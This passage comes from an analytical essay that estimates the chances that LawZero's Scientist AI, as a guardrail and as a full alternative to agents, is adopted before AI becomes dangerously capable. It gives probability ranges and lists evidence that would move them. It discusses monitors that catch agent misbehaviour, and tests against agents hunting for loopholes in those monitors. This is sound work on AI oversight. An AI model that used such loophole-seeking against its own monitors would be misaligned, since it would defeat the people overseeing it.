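The posterior in Scientist AI is over statements. The protein experiment by Filbry and colleagues showed that language models can do this kind of inference when someone supplies the hypotheses and probabilities. That is only part of the task, but it is a better start than Bayesian neural networks had on problems of comparable interest, so it justifies a smaller discount on the chance that the method works.

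Reusing existing models should shorten the delay that Hobbhahn described. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training Scientist AI would be closer to the initial training of language models than to reinforcement learning. This argument is strong for the fine-tuned version but weaker for the full alternative, which needs training from scratch.

MaxRa, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, suggested that if AI systems end up designing the most consequential AI, they might make more Bayesian designs practical. The old record would then be a poor guide, since it reflects what human researchers could build in a few years. But the same AI systems would also improve ordinary agents, so this would help Bayesian designs catch up only if Bayesian research benefits more, or if people choose to direct the effort there.

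The guardrail also suits Bayesian methods better than most of the tasks in the record. Unlike the test problems van der Wilk criticised, it involves deciding whether to allow an action, and it can refuse when unsure. The retina experiment had the same structure and produced some of the best results for any Bayesian method of the period. This similarity is the strongest reason to discount predictions about the guardrail less than those about the full alternative.

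Demand for safety is probably stronger now than demand for uncertainty estimates was in 2017. Companies already use other models to monitor their agents. Wiblin suggested banks and the armed forces as early customers for a safer system, even if it were less capable, and Bengio agreed that such high-risk fields would be natural places to start. Bengio also hopes a coalition of governments will fund advanced AI with strong safety guarantees, which would provide a route to adoption that does not depend on the leading companies.

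However, these customers want a safeguard that works, whether or not it is Bayesian. Temperature scaling, which does not require a posterior, met part of the demand for calibration, and LawZero's guardrail will likewise compete with ordinary monitors that improve every few months. Strong demand makes companies more likely to try the guardrail, but it also attracts competitors.

### Separate ranges for the guardrail and the full alternative

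For this estimate, the guardrail succeeds if a leading AI company uses it before AI becomes dangerously capable and it catches serious misbehaviour that other monitors miss. The full alternative succeeds if, before then, companies or governments choose an agent that is built on Scientist AI's principles and is capable enough to replace ordinary agents. The figures below are judgements.

| | Guardrail | Full alternative |
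|---|---|---|
| Chance that it ever works | 50–80% | 20–50% |
| Chance of adoption if it works, before the discount | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of adoption if it works, after the discount | 25–40% | 10–25% |
| Mean wait | 1.5–3 years | 5–12 years |
| Chance of arriving first, if dangerous capability takes 1.1–2.6 years | 27–63% | 8–34% |
| **Overall chance after the discount** | **3–20%** | **0.2–4%** |
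| Overall chance without the discount | 7–25% | 1–9% |
| Overall chance after the discount, if dangerous capability takes 10 years | 10–28% | 1–8% |

The discount lowers the guardrail's chance of adoption by between a fifth and a half. Laplace's rule with a correlation of 0.5 suggests a cut of half, but the cut should be smaller if the guardrail's easier task and the demand for monitors make adoption more likely. The cut for the full alternative is between a half and four-fifths, because companies would have to change how they train their most valuable systems and someone would have to pay for a full-scale model.

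The shorter waits are based on LawZero's plans for products in 2027 and Bengio's expectation that an agent could take years. The longer ones allow for delays, though the Bayesian record provides little evidence on whether to expect them. The overall ranges are wide because the low end combines every pessimistic figure and the high end every optimistic one. The factors are also not fully independent, since a guardrail that clearly worked would be easier to sell.

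For the guardrail, the discount matters less than the waiting times. Removing the discount raises the top of the range only from 20% to 25%, while changing the wait for dangerous capability to 10 years raises the bottom from 3% to 10%. For the full alternative, the discount and the date have similar effects.

Scientist AI may deserve funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. Bengio argues for it because of the size of the disaster he wants to prevent, and a 4% chance of a much safer kind of AI could be worth far more than C$300 million. But the range of probabilities is a reason not to rely on Scientist AI alone. A plan built on it would also need a pause, other safeguards, or both.

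### What should change these estimates

LawZero's planned comparison of small models trained from scratch would provide the most useful evidence about whether the method works. Suppose such a model has a 60% chance of being more honest than an ordinary one and equally capable if the full method will eventually work, and a 20% chance if it won't. That result would raise a 35% estimate that the method will work to 62%, and a failed comparison would lower it to 21%. Results from only one size of model should count for less than a benefit that persists as the models grow.

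Several other observations should also move the ranges:

- **A finished data pipeline.** In April 2026, Bengio described the software that labels claims and facts as a short-term goal, in reply to a question about the next 3 to 12 months. The July paper gave only requirements for it. If LawZero releases a working version by April 2027, the shorter waits become more plausible, and a long delay would favour the longer ones.
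- **Accuracy on questions with known answers.** In tests on small invented worlds, the Explainer should have to find the hypotheses itself. Success would address the weakest point in the approximation. If the predictor gave the same answer to "X is true" and "most experts say X" even when the evidence separates them, the estimate for both versions should fall.
- **Tests against determined agents.** The guardrail should face agents that LawZero did not train and that are actively looking for loopholes. Catching attacks that existing monitors miss would raise its chance of working and of adoption. Good results on careless agents alone would support only the lower end of the range.
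- **The computation needed for each answer.** A guardrail that makes an agent several times slower would probably lose to an ordinary monitor, as sampling lost to point estimates.
- **A paying user.** Regular use by a leading company would largely remove the discount on the guardrail's adoption. For the full alternative, the equivalent would be a commitment of billions to train a large model from scratch.
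- **The pace of ordinary AI.** If METR finds that the speed-up has grown, or that it extends to poorly defined tasks, the wait for dangerous capability should shrink. If 2028 ends without anything close to a superhuman AI researcher, the wait should lengthen considerably.
- **A pause limited to agents.** This would improve the odds of both versions without any technical progress at LawZero, and it would help the full alternative more in proportion, because that version is the one most likely to run out of time.
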